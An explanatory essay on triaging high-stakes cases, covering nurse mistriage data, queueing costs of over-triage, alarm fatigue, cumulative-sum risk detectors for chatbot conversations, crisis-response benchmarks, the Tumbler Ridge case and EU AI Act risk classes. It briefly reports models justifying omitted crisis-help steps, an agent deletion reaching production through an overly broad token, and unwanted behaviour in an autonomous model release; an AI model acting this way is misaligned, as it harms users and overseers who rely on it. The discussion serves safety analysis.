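Emergency nurses have far more information than someone reading an inbox, and they still make many errors. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage level nurses assigned with the care patients went on to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California.

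The nurses mistriaged 32% of patients, over-triaging 29% and under-triaging 3%. The 3% isn't directly comparable to ChatGPT Health's 52%, because it is a share of all patients and the 52% is a share of emergencies. A closer comparison uses only the patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention. The nurses put 66% of them in the top two of the five triage levels, and so missed about a third.

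The comparison is still rough. Sax and colleagues judged the nurses using information that arrived after triage, by which time some patients may have got worse. Also, a patient whom a nurse rates lower stays in a waiting room near medical staff, whereas one whom a chatbot rates lower may stay at home. But a trigger with a sensitivity of 90%, like the one in the clinic's table, would do better than these nurses did in person.

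### What needless escalations do to a queue

With over-triage so common among both nurses and chatbots, its cost depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose one nurse reviews 10 escalated cases an hour on average. Cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, the nurse takes them in order of arrival, and review times vary around six minutes, with many short reviews and a few long ones. (In queueing theory this is an M/M/1 queue.) If *λ* cases arrive per hour and the nurse can handle *μ*, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

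1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

When 8 cases arrive per hour, each one takes 1/(10 − 8) hours on average, or 30 minutes, including six minutes of review. At 9.5 cases per hour, the average is 1/(10 − 9.5), or 2 hours. So 1.5 needless escalations per hour increase the workload by 19% but quadruple the average time per case. If more than 10 cases keep arriving each hour, the queue keeps growing.

Clinics usually try to protect urgent cases by giving them their own queue. Suppose the nurse always takes high-priority cases first but doesn't interrupt a review that has already started. The average times are then:

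| High-priority arrivals per hour | Low-priority arrivals per hour | Time for a high-priority case | Time for a low-priority case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 14 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 4 | 5.5 | 16 minutes | 3 hours 16 minutes |
| 6 | 3.5 | 20 minutes | 4 hours 51 minutes |

With separate queues, a case correctly labeled high-priority is finished in about 16 minutes, even when the nurse is almost fully occupied. But a critical case that the sorter wrongly puts in the low-priority queue takes more than three hours, compared with two hours if there were no priorities.

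In the last row, the total workload is the same, but the sorter has moved two more routine cases an hour into the high-priority queue. Correctly labelled emergencies wait only about five minutes longer, while the mislabelled one waits an hour and a half longer because every promoted case goes ahead of it. Over-triage therefore mostly harms the patients whom the sorter has under-triaged.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than this model predicts. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits before review would be half as long. A rush of messages on Monday morning would make the waits then much longer than the average. Reviewers can also work faster when the backlog grows, but then they look at each case less closely.

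### Ignored alerts and unread drafts

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they become more frequent, particularly when most are false or repetitive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one they received in a visit. A busy clinician may be right to dismiss a reminder seen many times before. In the clinic's example, though, nearly nine in ten escalated messages are routine, so a nurse will learn from experience to expect nothing serious.

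An early trial in Denmark shows that a working alarm doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. The software flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls as possible cardiac arrests, but only one in eight of the flagged calls was a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls. They recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

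Dispatchers may have discounted the alerts because seven in eight were wrong. But they already recognised nine in ten of these arrests unaided, so even fully trusted alerts could have helped only a little. The speech recognition is also several generations old. A modern system would probably produce fewer false alarms, but it would still produce some where emergencies are rare.

People can also trust software too much. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without changing a word. This was a small simulation, and doctors might take more care with real patients, or less at the end of a long day. Still,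 a clinic can't assume that a message is safe because a doctor approved the reply.

Lowering the trigger's threshold would help with only some of these failures. It would catch more cases like the asthma attack, where the model identified the danger but didn't act on it. It would do little when the message lacks the decisive fact, such as a glucose reading, because the sorter has to ask for it or look it up. If staff respond to writing style instead of need, the clinic has to change what they look at. Each needless escalation caused by a lower threshold also lengthens the delays and gives the nurses another reason to ignore the next alert.

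## Cases that become critical while they are being handled

A student's conversation about an essay may be correctly labeled "homework" at intake, but two hours later the student may start talking about wanting to die. A trigger that runs only at intake can't detect that change.

### Labels that can change

A label given once is based only on the first message, whereas a person or program works out a revisable label again after each new message, test result or action, using all the information so far. Emergency department nurses do something similar when they recheck patients in the waiting room.

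A system that revises labels also needs a rule for lowering them. If the label depends only on the latest message, the student goes to a counsellor's queue at message 40 and back to the homework route at message 41, when they ask about a footnote. It seems safer to let software raise a label but require a person to lower it. The drawback is that a false alarm then lasts until someone clears it.

### Checking each message on its own

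The simplest way to revise a label is to run the intake trigger again on every message. If the trigger wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations that it flags at least once in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a trigger that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will flag about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations at least once. To flag only 1% of those conversations, it could be wrong on no more than about one message in 5,000.

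In practice, false alarms cluster around certain users. A crime novelist might set off the trigger 30 times in one afternoon, while most people who ask for recipes never do. This clustering lowers the 39%, but it also means the same novelists and nurses are wrongly flagged repeatedly.

A threshold strict enough to avoid this will miss danger that builds gradually. Suppose the student asks about the essay's structure, then about a citation, and then mentions over three messages that they have been giving their things away, that they haven't slept for days, and that grades won't matter after Friday. Each remark could be innocent, since students move out, stay up before exams and finish term on Fridays. A trigger that evaluates each message separately would probably not fire on any of the five.

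### Adding up weak evidence

The cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, keeps a running total of the evidence. For each turn *t*, it computes the log-likelihood ratio

*ℓ*ₜ = log [ P(turn *t* | critical) / P(turn *t* | routine) ],

which is positive if the turn is more typical of a critical conversation and negative if it is more typical of a routine one. It adds this to the total, but never lets the total fall below zero:

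*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *ℓ*ₜ), starting from *S*₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. With invented scores for the student's five messages and a threshold of 2.5, the totals are:

| Turn | Message | Score | Total with reset | Total without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay structure | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Citation | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | Giving things away | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
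| 4 | Not sleeping | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Grades won't matter | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The alarm comes on the fifth turn, although every score is below half the threshold. Without the reset, the two ordinary questions would help offset the later remarks, and an hour of homework could offset almost anything that followed.

A total of 2.8 means that the last three messages are together about 16 times as likely in a critical conversation as in a routine one (e^2.8 ≈ 16). If one conversation in 1,000 becomes critical, these messages raise the chance to about 1.6%. The actual chance is a little lower, because the reset picks the starting point that makes the evidence look strongest. With the figures used earlier for the clinic, a review was worthwhile above 1%, so somebody should read the conversation, but a 1.6% chance wouldn't justify sending an ambulance.

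Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. If the scores are correct and the turns independent, a harmless conversation runs for at least e^*h* turns on average before a false alarm. Once a conversation has become critical, the alarm takes roughly *h* divided by the average score per turn. With an average score of 0.9, the trade-off is:

| Threshold | Average harmless turns before a false alarm, at least | Turns from change to alarm |
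|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 4.6 | 100 | 5 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 8.5 | 5,000 | 9 |

This is a good tradeoff because each tenfold reduction in false alarms takes only two or three more turns. The setting in the last row limits false alarms to about 1% of harmless 50-turn conversations. But the student gave only three hints, so a detector set that high would not have raised an alarm before the conversation ended. If the hints were weaker, averaging 0.2, it would need more than 40 turns.

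The assumptions behind these figures don't hold in real conversations. The detector treats the student's three remarks as separate pieces of evidence, but a student who is just moving out at the end of term might well make all three. The detector also counts "I'm so tired" five times if somebody writes it five times, even though the repeats add no evidence.

The running total also assumes that a conversation changes once and stays changed. A person may mention a plan to die, worth 2 points, and then ask four ordinary questions at −0.5 each, which return the total to zero. The earlier warning is also lost if the total restarts at zero with each new chat. Estimating the scores requires examples of what people write before a crisis becomes obvious.

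A language model can avoid some false alarms by rereading the whole conversation after each message, since it can recognise a repeated remark or an end-of-term explanation. But each rereading could also raise a new false alarm, so the developer should set the threshold by the share of conversations flagged, not the share of messages.

### What chatbots do once the danger shows

A detector is useful only if the handler does something different as a result. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tested this with 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply, such as recognising the distress, calming the person or naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted the criteria, and the clinicians reworded nearly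 nine in ten and added many more. Three other language models then judged the replies, and agreed with clinicians somewhat better than clinicians agreed with one another.

Of the 25 models tested, the median met 71% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%. The clinicians' reference replies met 99%, but the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one step the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. Most of these failures were incomplete or generic guidance, which is much less serious than offering no route to help. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, they found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which would still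 be a lot of people if real conversations are similar.

On average, the models scored about the same whether the person was thinking about self-harm, planning it or acting on it. One model's service returned no response in 34% of the conversations that followed an escalating pattern, but in under 1% of those about planning a suicide. Whatever filter was responsible seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger.

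Many of the omissions may reflect a model's standards more than its abilities. Rein and colleagues showed models their own failed replies beside replies that included the missing step. When given the criterion, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but without the criterion they mostly preferred their own. On the steps for getting help, the models argued in 39% of their explanations that leaving the step out was right. The study doesn't establish whether the models or the clinicians judged better.

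Models scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%). This gap may not show that models get worse as a conversation goes on, because the longer conversations may have been harder, and nearly all had only three user messages. The scoring also contributed to the gap, because it counted only the last reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations that Rein and colleagues examined, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. They also asked three clinicians to rate the safety of each chatbot reply, but dropped the ratings because the clinicians agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Anyone who wants to find the exact turn at which a conversation went wrong will probably have the same trouble.

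Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and it also cuts off the evidence needed to revise the stakes label.

Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns by the company Mpathic, in which models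 also handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

### ChatGPT in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The model might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards were supposed to prevent. In a long conversation, the handler may therefore become less safe while the stakes rise.

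The distress router that OpenAI announced a week later was one response. It worked message by message, so the label it gave a conversation was revisable. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. According to Turley's statement in Willison, the switch was temporary, so a conversation could return to the ordinary model. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers on its $5 plan, it argued that the fast default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now did better on safety benchmarks. There is little reason to switch if the default model is as safe as the specialist one, but whether the benchmarks show that depends on how well they represent a conversation in its third hour.

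OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the newest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to a footnote, a useful detector will raise some false alarms at such low rates.

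OpenAI has since extended the check across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that a later chat can draw on for a limited time. They address the problem that the total restarts from zero in every new chat. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting levels, so 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a note can carry over into the user's next conversation.

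### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then examined the account, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026, according to police, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and wounded about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life.

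Within two weeks of the shooting, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had urged managers to contact the police.

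Detection at intake worked, since the software flagged the account and people read the messages. If OpenAI made an error, it was at the final threshold, or in treating that decision as finished. The ban closed the case, but the danger may have grown over the next eight months. The ban also cut off the company's best source of further evidence, at least from that account. The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed and which the company found only after her name became public. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, so no single company had the whole record.

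OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a potential risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. That is only weak evidence for the new rule, because anyone revising a rule after a disaster will make sure it covers that disaster. She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria several months earlier. A change of criteria is as good a reason to revise a label as a new message, but she didn't mention any re-examination of accounts banned under the old criteria.

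OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. The more serious cases go to investigators, who assess the risk using structured criteria. The company notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The user therefore loses privacy at the first review, before any referral. In August 2025 OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

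An invented example shows what a lower threshold might cost. Suppose that ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack:

| | Strict threshold | Flexible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attacks referred | 4 | 7 |
| Harmless users referred | 100 | 1,000 |

The flexible threshold adds three attackers and 900 harmless people, or 300 for each attacker. That may be well worth it if the police start with a tactful phone call, but it is harder to defend if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. If people learn that venting to a chatbot can bring the police, some will stop confiding in it, and the company will lose the warning signs and the chance to calm them down.

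In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Whether that is true depends on what the messages contained and what officers could lawfully have done about them eight months before the attack. Outsiders can't easily judge this because OpenAI, according to the province's attorney general, has refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

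Even with the full history, one case couldn't show how often the reviewers are wrong. Measuring that would require knowing how many accounts they examined and didn't refer, and how many of those accounts' owners later hurt somebody. One massacre among 100 such accounts would be damning, but if there were 100,000, the threshold might have been about as good as anyone could have set. The number of owners who hurt somebody could also be higher than one. The public learned about this account because the attack was so terrible, and nobody may ever trace an assault at home to a chat.

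OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. We can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many of the people referred were dangerous and how many dangerous people the company didn't refer. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027.

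### Actions that can't be undone

With an AI agent, the stakes can change from one action to the next. An agent may read a file, which is harmless, and then run a command that deletes a database. An organisation can therefore leave the task unlabelled and put a *checkpoint* before certain actions, where the agent waits for a person or a separate program to approve. These actions typically include deleting data, sending money, publishing something and expanding the agent's own permissions.

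Judging the stakes at a checkpoint is often easier than at intake, because the agent has to state what it is about to do. But the text of a command can still mislead, since the same deletion is trivial in a test environment and disastrous in production. An overly broad token, like the one at PocketOS, can let a deletion meant for the test environment reach production. A checkpoint should therefore assess what the command can reach with the credentials in use and tell the reviewer in plain terms, for example that approval will erase the only copy of the customers' bookings.

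Checking every action would bring back compounding false alarms. If an agent takes 200 actions in a task, a check that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions would interrupt 87% of harmless tasks. A person who has to approve all 200 will soon approve them without reading. If only two of the 200 are irreversible, it makes sense to check only those two.

Often the agent can make the first step reversible instead of asking a person to review it. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of being a mistake, and a permanent mistake costs 5,000 units. Having a person review the command costs 5 units and catches 90% of mistakes. Taking a snapshot of the data costs 1 unit and reduces the loss from a mistake to 50 units, the cost of restoring the data.

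| Before deleting | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 |
| Ask a person | 5 + 0.002 × 5,000 = 15 |
| Take a snapshot | 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 |
| Take a snapshot and ask | 1 + 5 + 0.002 × 50 = 6.1 |

Taking the snapshot costs less than asking, and once it exists, asking is no longer worthwhile. The snapshot also works when nobody knows the stakes. If the data turned out to be worth ten times as much, asking would cost 105 units on average, while the snapshot would still cost 2 as long as the data was no harder to restore. An agent can similarly hold a drafted email for ten minutes before sending it, or try a change on 1% of the records first.

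A reversible step helps only if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be reversed. If a deleted folder is recoverable for 30 days, it is lost when its owner first looks for it on day 31. Some harm can't be reversed at all. For example, nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of private data once a stranger has copied it.

Developers can apply the same idea to a whole model. During a limited, monitored internal release of a model that works autonomously for very long periods, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. Because the release was limited, the company could pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access.

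Checkpoints apply to actions, so they don't catch omissions. An agent handling the clinic's inbox could book the patient with the sore calf for next week without reaching a checkpoint, because a booking is easy to change. But the delay can't be reversed, so the clinic would also have to recheck messages the agent has already closed.

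## Risk categories in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also sorts by risk in advance, but it sorts AI systems rather than the cases they handle. A company determines its product's risk class before selling it, and the class doesn't depend on which messages arrive later. In the clinic example, the class determines what the maker of the message sorter has to test, document and report, but it gives the staff no information about the message from the patient with the sore calf.

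### Four levels and two routes

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, sets out four levels of risk:

| Level | What the Act does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Social scoring |
| High | Imposes duties before and after sale | Software that ranks emergency calls |
| Limited | Requires openness about the use of AI | A customer service chatbot |
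| Minimal or none | Imposes no specific duties | A spam filter |

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if those laws require a third party to assess the product. Article 6(2) covers specific uses listed in Annex III, across eight areas that include education, employment and essential services. A use that isn't on the list can't be high-risk under Article 6(2), however dangerous it is, unless the Commission adds it.

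The most detailed interpretation of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably start from them. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted it by early December.

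### Why the purpose decides the class

A system's risk class depends on its *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The *provider* is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The provider has to determine the class before the system goes on sale, without waiting to see how people use it.

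Adding a human reviewer doesn't change an AI system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer can't alter what a system is for, and that human oversight is required of high-risk systems, so it can't exempt them from the category. A vendor therefore can't make a system that sorts patients by urgency low-risk by having a nurse confirm every label. This seems right, given that more than a third of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation sent each flawed AI draft unedited. A reviewer affects the classification only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

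If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, so splitting a system into parts doesn't preserve an exemption that one part could have claimed by itself. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A part keeps its own class only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the decision.

### Emergency calls and patient triage

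The entry closest to the clinic is point 5(d) of Annex III. It covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", but the grammar is awkward. The Commission reads the clause as covering systems that dispatch triage systems or prioritise their dispatch, which makes little sense, since nobody dispatches a triage system. Its examples are clearer:

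| System | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Classifies emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a waiting queue, while a person decides what to do | High-risk |
| Sets the order of patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Assesses the urgency of chats with an emergency mental health service | High-risk |
| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out relevant keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
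| Schedules medical appointments | Outside point 5(d) |
| Shows rescuers where casualties are and their temperature, without ranking them | Within point 5(d), but exempt |

The Commission classes the crisis chatbot as high-risk because it steers the response, may misclassify people, and performs the first emergency triage. The same reasons would apply to any system that sorts people in danger before they reach someone who can help.

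Small differences in function can determine whether software is high-risk. Software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords is not on the high-risk list, but software that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency is, because it helps to classify the call. A vendor could therefore make a transcription tool high-risk by having it highlight the word "unconscious" in red. The Copenhagen software that alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests would also be high-risk.

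### The exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls within a listed use, provided that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate messages.
2. It improves the result of finished human work, for instance by tidying the wording of a nurse's reply.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
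4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by fetching the clinic's general guidance on leg pain.

The third condition could cover a quality-control tool that compares last month's triage decisions with earlier ones, but it wouldn't cover a tool that proposed new labels for messages still waiting.

Sorting documents can count as a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's example, software files visa papers into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary". The software would lose the exemption if it ranked the papers by merit, hid any of them, marked some as more useful than others or suggested what to do next. The Commission doesn't regard scoring and ranking as narrow procedural tasks because they involve a value judgement about the case. A specific recommendation doesn't count as preparation either, even if a person makes the final decision.

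A system cannot be exempt if it performs *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or finances. Software that uses a patient's message to estimate how ill they are therefore probably cannot be exempt. The exemptions also do not apply to systems that are high-risk by the product route.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many providers expect. But once a system meets an exemption condition and does no profiling, nobody has to assess separately how much harm it could do, and the Commission accepts that some risks may remain. The exemption therefore depends on the form of the task, even though tasks of the same form can have very different stakes.

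### Three designs for the clinic

Suppose the clinic is in the EU and is choosing between three products. One sorts messages by department, one sorts them by urgency, and one reads appointment requests and books a slot.

*Sorting by department* most closely resembles filing visa papers. In an ordinary clinic, it probably falls outside point 5(d), because it isn't meant to handle emergency calls or triage emergency patients. If an emergency service used it, the provider could try to claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, as long as the categories described only the kind of work. The sorter that Gatto and colleagues described would not meet that condition, because one of its categories is "urgent".

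However, the draft doesn't address neutral categories that determine who reads a message. The Commission's example qualifies only if the software hides nothing. A visa officer can presumably open every folder, but filing the calf message under "appointments" hides it from the clinic's nurses, so even a neutral category may not qualify there.

The rule on linked components partly deals with this. Suppose the department sorter forwards only messages labelled "symptoms" to an urgency sorter. The two would count as one system if they jointly influence how soon a patient gets care. This is sensible because the first label determines whether the urgency sorter receives the message about the calf. It is less clear who would be responsible if the clinic bought the two products from different companies and connected them itself.

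*Sorting by urgency* can't use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because it ranks patients, and the bar on profiling probably rules out the other exemptions too. But the exemptions matter only if the system is on the list. The Commission interprets "emergency calls" using an EU telecoms law under which such messages go to an officially recognised emergency answering point, and a clinic's inbox isn't one. The Act doesn't define "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and the draft's section on the phrase discusses only how it relates to medical-device law. The phrase could cover only systems in emergency departments and similar services or, more broadly, any software that looks for emergencies among patients, wherever it runs.

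Medical-device law adds a second uncertainty. The emergency department sorter and crisis chatbot in the Commission's examples do no clinical assessment or diagnosis. An urgency sorter that infers a possible clot from a sore calf and breathlessness arguably does assess the patient, so it may be a medical device. If it is, and device law requires a third-party assessment, it is high-risk by the product route even if the clinic isn't an emergency service. If it isn't a device, its class depends on how broadly a court reads point 5(d). An urgency sorter is probably high-risk by one route or the other, but a vendor could argue that neither applies.

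*The scheduler* is the easiest to classify. The Commission places software for booking medical appointments outside point 5(d) because nobody intends it for any of the listed uses and it has nothing to do with life-threatening emergencies. The second reason is false for the calf message, but the first is enough. The Norfolk patient's change-of-address form shows that such messages are foreseeable, but that doesn't change the classification. If the scheduler converses with patients, it must tell them that they are dealing with an AI, but this wouldn't help the patient with the clot.

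The consequences of a scheduler's failure might count under the product route, which treats a component as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, even if its maker built it only for convenience. A scheduler inside a larger medical device might meet that test, but one sold separately would not. Even then, the provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the patient asked for an appointment and got one.

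Suppose the scheduler's maker adds a model that looks for warning signs and alerts a nurse, to make the product safer. This second purpose looks much more like triage, so the whole product may become high-risk. A competitor whose scheduler has no such check has no high-risk duties. Adding a fixed notice that tells patients to phone for help in an emergency wouldn't change the scheduler's risk class. A list of warning words written by hand might not count as AI at all, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. The rules may therefore favour a crude check, or none, over a good one. One reason to treat the two products differently is that patients and staff may rely on a check that doesn't work. But a small company could reasonably decide to leave the check out.

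### General-purpose systems

The clinic might paste its messages into a general chatbot instead of using any of the three products. In the European Commission's view, if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of the chatbot's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

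Taken literally, this would make many general chatbots high-risk by default, since any capable one can rank messages by urgency. It also fits poorly with the Act's definitions, which treat foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. A court might well adopt a narrower view. The crisis-chatbot example concerns people contacting an emergency mental health service, so it doesn't settle the question. A homework assistant doesn't obviously become a crisis chatbot when a student writes about wanting to die.

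If the clinic uses the chatbot for triage even though the provider has clearly excluded that use, responsibility can move to the clinic. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clinic that ignores such a restriction could therefore have to meet the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

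### When the duties begin

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards for providers to follow. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

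The duties for a system that sorts cases by urgency may start eight months later if it is a medical device. When a system is high-risk under both Annex III and the product route, the provider follows the assessment procedure in device law, but the amendments don't specify which start date applies. The Commission's draft suggests the later date, because it applies Annex III only when the product route doesn't apply.

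A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a sorter before the relevant date can keep selling that model without taking on the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave a mediocre sorter unchanged. For systems meant for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) must still register the system in an EU database. The amendments removed two items from the form but kept the registration requirement. The provider must also write down its reasons before putting the system on the market or into service, and show them to regulators on request.

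### The class and the individual case

Critics can object that the classes are based on a system's purpose, while stakes vary from case to case. The appointment scheduler in the example receives a message on which somebody's life may depend, and there can be many such messages. Suppose that one in five patients is critical in the emergency departments that use a triage tool, but only one in 600 messages is critical for a popular scheduler. If the tool handles 10,000 patients a week and the scheduler 3 million messages, the tool handles 2,000 critical cases and the scheduler 5,000. Purpose is a reasonable guide to the share of a system's cases that are emergencies, but a poor guide to their total number.

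Defenders of the Act reasonably reply that a provider has to know before the sale what to test and document, and it can't know the stakes of messages that nobody has written yet. If duties depended on the stakes of each case, the provider would learn its duties only after the case had gone well or badly. If every system that might receive a message about an emergency were high-risk, the category would include every contact form with a free-text box. Regulators could not supervise all of those, and the emergency department's tool would get less of their attention.

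The Act also regulates high-risk systems after their initial classification. Article 9 requires the provider to manage a system's risks throughout its life, including those from foreseeable misuse. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits and override it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after the sale, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, to the authorities within set deadlines. Some deployers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that they must do this before using the system and update the assessment if relevant circumstances change.

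For a high-risk urgency sorter, these duties apply to individual cases. Its provider would have to consider in advance that patients mention symptoms in passing, and investigate if it learned that the sorter had missed a clot. But it might not find out, because a patient who dies after the sorter labels their message routine may never appear in its records. Whether it finds out depends largely on what it has to monitor, which the amendments leave fairly open. The Commission will no longer impose a binding template for monitoring plans and will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

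The safeguards reach other systems much less:

| Safeguard | High-risk system | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Outside Annex III and the product route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes | No | No |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Yes | No | No |
| Written reasons for not being high-risk | Not applicable | Yes | No |
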